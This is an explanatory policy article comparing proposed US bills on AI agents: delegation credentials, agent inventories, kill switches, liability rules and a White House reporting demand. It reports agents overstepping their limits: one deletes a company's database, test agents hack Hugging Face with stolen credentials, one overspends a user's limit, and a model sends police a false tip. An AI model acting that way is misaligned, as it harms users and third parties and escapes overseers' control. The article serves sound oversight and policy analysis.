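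A $600 booking against a $250 limit would breach the duty to follow instructions, and the FTC could seek penalties or remove the provider from its register. But the bill doesn't specify who would bear the traveller's loss. Davis Wright Tremaine makes this point with a nearly identical example, in which a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

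The bill would do more to prevent the overcharge than to compensate for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have to identify or write standards for limited-scope delegated credentials that the user can withdraw at any time. If those credentials could include a spending limit, they would stop the $600 booking. The bill would also legally require the largest platforms to build the interface, which they have had little reason to do so far.

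The bill would help much less with the other kinds of failure. A cloud host such as Railway presumably has far fewer than 50 million customers, and the bill is about consumers' agents, not coding tools. OpenAI's test agents were not acting for any user when they attacked Hugging Face, so a register of trustworthy agents would not have included them.

### Finding the agents on a network

The Stop Rogue AI Act is narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Under the bill, NIST would write standards for organisations that want to keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them for prompt injection and data theft, and withdraw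 their access at any time.

NIST would have a year to do this. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. That could spread the standards quite widely, since suppliers often prefer to sell one version of a product to everyone. Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which support the bill, all sell network services or security, so they may gain customers from it.

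An inventory of agents wouldn't affect the hotel booking. The inventory might have helped PocketOS if it had led the company to check what its coding agent could access, but a small firm with no federal contract could ignore the standards. Hugging Face was already monitoring its network, and an identity standard would have helped it little against agents that used stolen credentials. The standards might have helped more at OpenAI if federal contracts had required the company to keep logs that its agents couldn't alter.

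### Who would hold the kill switch?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. On 6 August, Lieu was still pressing Congress to pass it that year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Under a bipartisan House bill, AI companies would control their own kill switches, but the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to use them. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the bill as generally covering systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model, end a user's access, and suspend individual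 accounts or risky uses.

The bill therefore allows narrower action than its name suggests. A provider could comply with an order by suspending one customer instead of withdrawing a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But the bill wouldn't require a provider to be able to single out one user's agent inside another company's product, such as Cursor.

It also wouldn't require a company to stop an ordinary malfunctioning agent. The department would act in emergencies involving catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) adds that the department would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred, and its response would have to be proportionate. The department couldn't go through that process for a hotel booking, or within the nine seconds an agent took to delete PocketOS's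 database.

The sponsors had the Hugging Face attack in mind, but OpenAI could already have stopped those agents. It didn't recognise what they were doing. The bill's duty to report certain incidents to the department and preserve the evidence is more useful for such a case. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff found on 27 June, someone outside the company might have asked why the test was still running. Whether the bill would have required that report depends on which incidents the duty covers.

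Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, but the money would not go to the victims.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Nikki Bhargava interprets the bill as covering the companies that train the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them, but not businesses that merely use ChatGPT. Some of those businesses already ask for a similar switch in their contracts with suppliers. A contractual switch may suit an ordinary deployment better than the bill, because the customer can decide when to use it.

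### Five ways to make someone pay

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent thinks existing law is enough, but the sponsors of three federal proposals and two model state bills evidently disagree.

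| Proposal | Fault the victim must prove | Who could be liable | Kind of harm | Can a contract shift the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness for some claims; only a dangerous defect for others | Developer; in some cases the deployer | Harm to businesses or consumers | Not by a waiver or an unreasonable limit |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Missing safeguards (developer); knowledge or recklessness (operator) | Developer and operator | Hacking | No provision reported |
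| CLAIM Act (draft) | None | Developer | Harm to outsiders | No provision reported |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | None | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophes only | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | A defect | Model developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever state product law covers | Not by a waiver, or by an indemnity for the model's developer |

**The AI LEAD Act** is the oldest and most general. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in late September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, settling whether software on a company's servers can count as a product. Victims could sue over a careless design or an inadequate warning. The developer would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective products, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against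 AI Developers*.

The bill's treatment of contracts would matter most to the traveller. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, courts could not enforce a term that waives a right or unreasonably limits liability for harm from an AI system. A court might therefore disregard the clause that caps a claim against Anthropic at six months' fees. The traveller would still have to show that the agent was defective and that an overcharge is the kind of harm the bill covers. The developer also wouldn't have to warn about "open and obvious" risks, and might argue that mistakes by agents are such a risk because everyone knows agents make them.

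The bill would also help victims when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer would be liable in its place and could seek the money from the developer later, which would give businesses a reason to check who built their agents. But the definition of "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make a traveller whose agent damaged a guesthouse's computers pay what a bankrupt start-up owed. Congress could prevent that by exempting consumers.

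The bill is meant to cover harm to businesses, but PocketOS and Hugging Face might not be able to sue under it themselves. Its summary lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as those who could sue, but not companies, so a business might have to persuade an attorney general to bring its case.

**The AI Agent Accountability Act** deals only with hacking. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, made it public on 1 October 2026. Sources differ on whether they had introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. In the release carried by Targeted News Service, they announced it.

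The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which liability currently depends on intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators promote AI agent liability bill to prevent malicious automated attacks"; 葉, 2026) describes two tests for liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The second test is oddly worded, since software can't be reckless in the legal sense. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) states more clearly that users would be liable for deploying an agent recklessly.

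Both kinds of liability could be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has suggested that executives might go to prison. OpenAI would have been both developer and operator in the Hugging Face attack. It had switched off its safeguards to test hacking ability, so it couldn't plausibly have denied knowing that its agents could hack. The dispute would have been over whether isolating them behind a shared package service was a reasonable safeguard. The bill would not affect the hotel booking. It probably wouldn't cover PocketOS either, because the company's own agent used a key from its own code.

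**The CLAIM Act** is a draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face could then have sued OpenAI without showing what a careful company would have done on 27 June. The guesthouse owner would benefit even more, because she couldn't afford experts to prove carelessness. The draft would help the traveller less, because the traveller is the agent's user rather than a third party.

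**The ARCH Act** (*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*) is one of two model bills that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written for state legislatures. Neither has legal force unless a state passes it. The act would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable because it treats training and releasing such a model as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. It would impose no liability on deployers, platforms or users.

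The bill applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, seriously injures at least 500 people, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property in a year. Nearly 2.9 million travellers would have to lose $350 each to reach $1 billion, and an overcharge probably isn't damage to property anyway. The harm in the PocketOS and Hugging Face cases was far below these thresholds. The bill could apply to an agent that shut down a power grid, but it excludes the ordinary failures of agents by design.

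**The Frontier AI Product Liability Act**, the Future of Life Institute's other bill, has no such threshold and is much more relevant to oversight. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would have to consider whether a person could have understood, directed and overridden it in time to prevent the harm. Depending on how independently the model works, the bill refers to approval of each action, live monitoring, and the ability to halt the model. A control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" would not protect the developer.

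That clause fits the evidence on approval prompts better than anything in current law. A developer couldn't defend itself just by pointing to a stop button that nobody could press within nine seconds, or to a prompt that tired users approve without reading. The developer would also have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

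PocketOS's customers could sue Anthropic as the model's manufacturer, and might also sue Cursor as the company that built the model into a product. PocketOS could be jointly liable because it deployed the agent. Railway probably couldn't be held liable because it only hosted the database, although it could have prevented the loss with a delay. The bill leaves each state's limits on product claims in place, so the rule against recovering purely financial losses would still defeat most claims like the traveller's.

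Both model bills would prevent the developer of an advanced model from making anyone else cover its liability under the bills. Anthropic, for example, couldn't use its consumer indemnity to make a user reimburse it for the damages. But the ban applies only to indemnities that favour those developers, so a start-up that built an agent on Claude could still ask its business customers to reimburse it.

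### When one agent hires another

These proposals mostly assume that the victim can identify the agent that caused the harm. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that victims often won't be able to, because agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other companies' agents.

Suppose the traveller's agent asks a second company's agent to find a room and a third company's agent to pay. The second agent reports a price that leaves out fees, and the third never receives the $250 limit. Each does roughly what it was asked, and no person chose this combination of agents. Product liability law has rules for component makers, but they assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its own AI's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

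Srinivasan proposes a compulsory log of every hand-off, recording which agent acted, what it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that anyone could trace to its developer. Legislatures would then choose how to divide the loss. The options include joint and several liability, shares based on fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

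The presumption seems best for the traveller, who knows only the first company. That company chooses which outside agents its software may use and can demand logs from them. But it might respond by using only its own agents, which would hurt small specialists. A log alone would avoid that problem but wouldn't provide compensation, so the proposal needs both parts.

### The White House's demand

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. In a statement quoted by Stanciuc, it warned that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

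This is a demand from the executive branch, not a statute or a regulation. It gives victims no right to sue and sets no penalty on its own. It could still influence companies that sell to the government or fear its other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's models in June. If OpenAI had followed such a demand, it would have told Hugging Face sooner after recognising the attack as its own. The demand doesn't settle who must repair the harm when the model, the agent and the deployment belong to different companies.

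Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". The commitments make each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describe layers of controls and audits. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the Senate hearing reported by Roll Call that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

### Which duty each proposal creates

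The table separates direct duties from liability, which gives a company a reason to monitor or limit an agent but doesn't order it to.

| Proposal | Latest reported step | Monitor | Cap | Halt | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | In committee after introduction on 21 July 2026 | Agent's provider keeps live records | Agent's provider follows the user's instructions | Agent loses access when the user withdraws permission | Penalties only; nobody has to cover losses |
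| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced 9 September 2026 | Federal agencies and contractors | Federal agencies and contractors | Federal agencies and contractors | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Large AI companies report incidents and keep evidence | Large AI companies, if ordered | Large AI companies keep the ability, and use it if ordered | Penalties only |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | No direct duty | No direct duty | No direct duty | Developer, sometimes deployer |
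| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced 1 October 2026 | No direct duty | Developer needs reasonable safeguards against hacking | No direct duty | Developer and operator |
| CLAIM Act | Draft released 7 October 2026 | No direct duty | No direct duty | No direct duty | Developer |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | No direct duty | No direct duty | No direct duty | Developers of advanced models, for catastrophes |
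| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | Developer keeps records; monitoring affects whether the model is defective | Affects whether the model is defective | Affects whether the model is defective | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Issued 9 October 2026 | Companies report incidents, without a legal duty | Not covered | Not covered | Companies repair harm, without a legal duty |

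None of these proposals would have required Railway to delay deleting a customer's database. They also don't expressly require anyone to enforce a spending limit, although the AI AGENT Act's credentials could provide one. Their sponsors were responding mainly to agents that broke into other companies' systems, and those agents didn't need to spend anything.

Other proposals are broader. The Trump America AI Act, a March 2026 discussion draft, would have given developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic AI risks on the same day as Trahan's draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

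### Comparable measures abroad

Most of the closest European equivalents are already law. The EU's Product Liability Directive does much of what the AI LEAD Act would do, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to halt high-risk systems, though that requirement doesn't take effect for another year. Srinivasan argues that the AI Act has the same weakness as American law when a running agent calls another company's tool, because no single company sees the whole chain.

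European banking law has a precedent for Warner's right of delegation. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must let licensed companies see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. The companies must identify themselves, and the bank can refuse access only for good reasons such as suspected fraud. Unlike Warner's bill, the directive also assigns losses. The bank refunds an unauthorised payment first, then recovers the money from the licensed company if it was at fault. Congress could copy that arrangement for agents.

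Singapore's framework covers monitoring, limits and human approval more fully than any of the American bills, but it is only advice.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that new duties would help China. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst raised it at the September hearing, and *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply, in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill doesn't prescribe how companies develop their systems. The bill would also apply to foreign developers, who would have to name a representative in the United States to accept lawsuits before they could offer a system there. This answers part of the objection, because Chinese companies selling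 to Americans would have the same liability, but American companies could still lose customers in other countries if the new duties raised their prices.

Bhargava expects opposition to the Kill Switch Act because the controls are expensive to build and existing systems may lack them. But the Act's $500 million revenue threshold means few companies would have to pay for them, and those companies already suspend accounts and withdraw models.

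Platforms object to the AI AGENT Act for different reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that compulsory access could give attackers more ways in, and that agents acting only for their users would ignore the advertising that pays for many sites. The bill's defenders can reply that a separate interface with registered agents is easier to watch and close than thousands of disguised browser sessions. They have no good answer to the advertising objection, because the bill is partly meant to let customers avoid sponsored listings.

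People also worry about changing the hacking law for reasons other than industry's costs. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department. Bailey wouldn't bring charges over these attacks under the current law, but he doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology. Civil liberties groups had already asked the Ninth Circuit to read the same law narrowly in the Perplexity case, and Hawley and Murphy's test for developers could revive their concern. Security researchers deliberately build agents that can hack, so a criminal law based on what someone "should have known" might frighten them as well as OpenAI.

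Supporters have a good reply about the large companies. The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that reports of the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, argues that after several such attacks no company can claim it didn't know what its agents might do. Congress could protect researchers by adding a size threshold, as the Kill Switch Act does, or by limiting the new liability to civil claims. Ohm also pointed to the FTC's power over unfair business practices and to state tort law, neither of which requires proof of criminal intent.

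The bills that require records raise a privacy problem. A live log of everything an agent does for its user would be useful to the user in a dispute, but also to a thief or an investigator. Warner's bill restricts what the provider may do with the data, which addresses advertising but not court orders or break-ins.

Open-weight models raise the hardest objection to strict liability. Under the ARCH Act, a company that published a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants caused within five years. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they regard as useful for defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this, according to 葉. Although the ARCH Act wouldn't ban open-weight models, a company that can't recall a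 published model or find an insurer might decide not to publish one. The institute would presumably reply that the thresholds exclude ordinary accidents, so a publisher has to worry only if its model could help cause a disaster.
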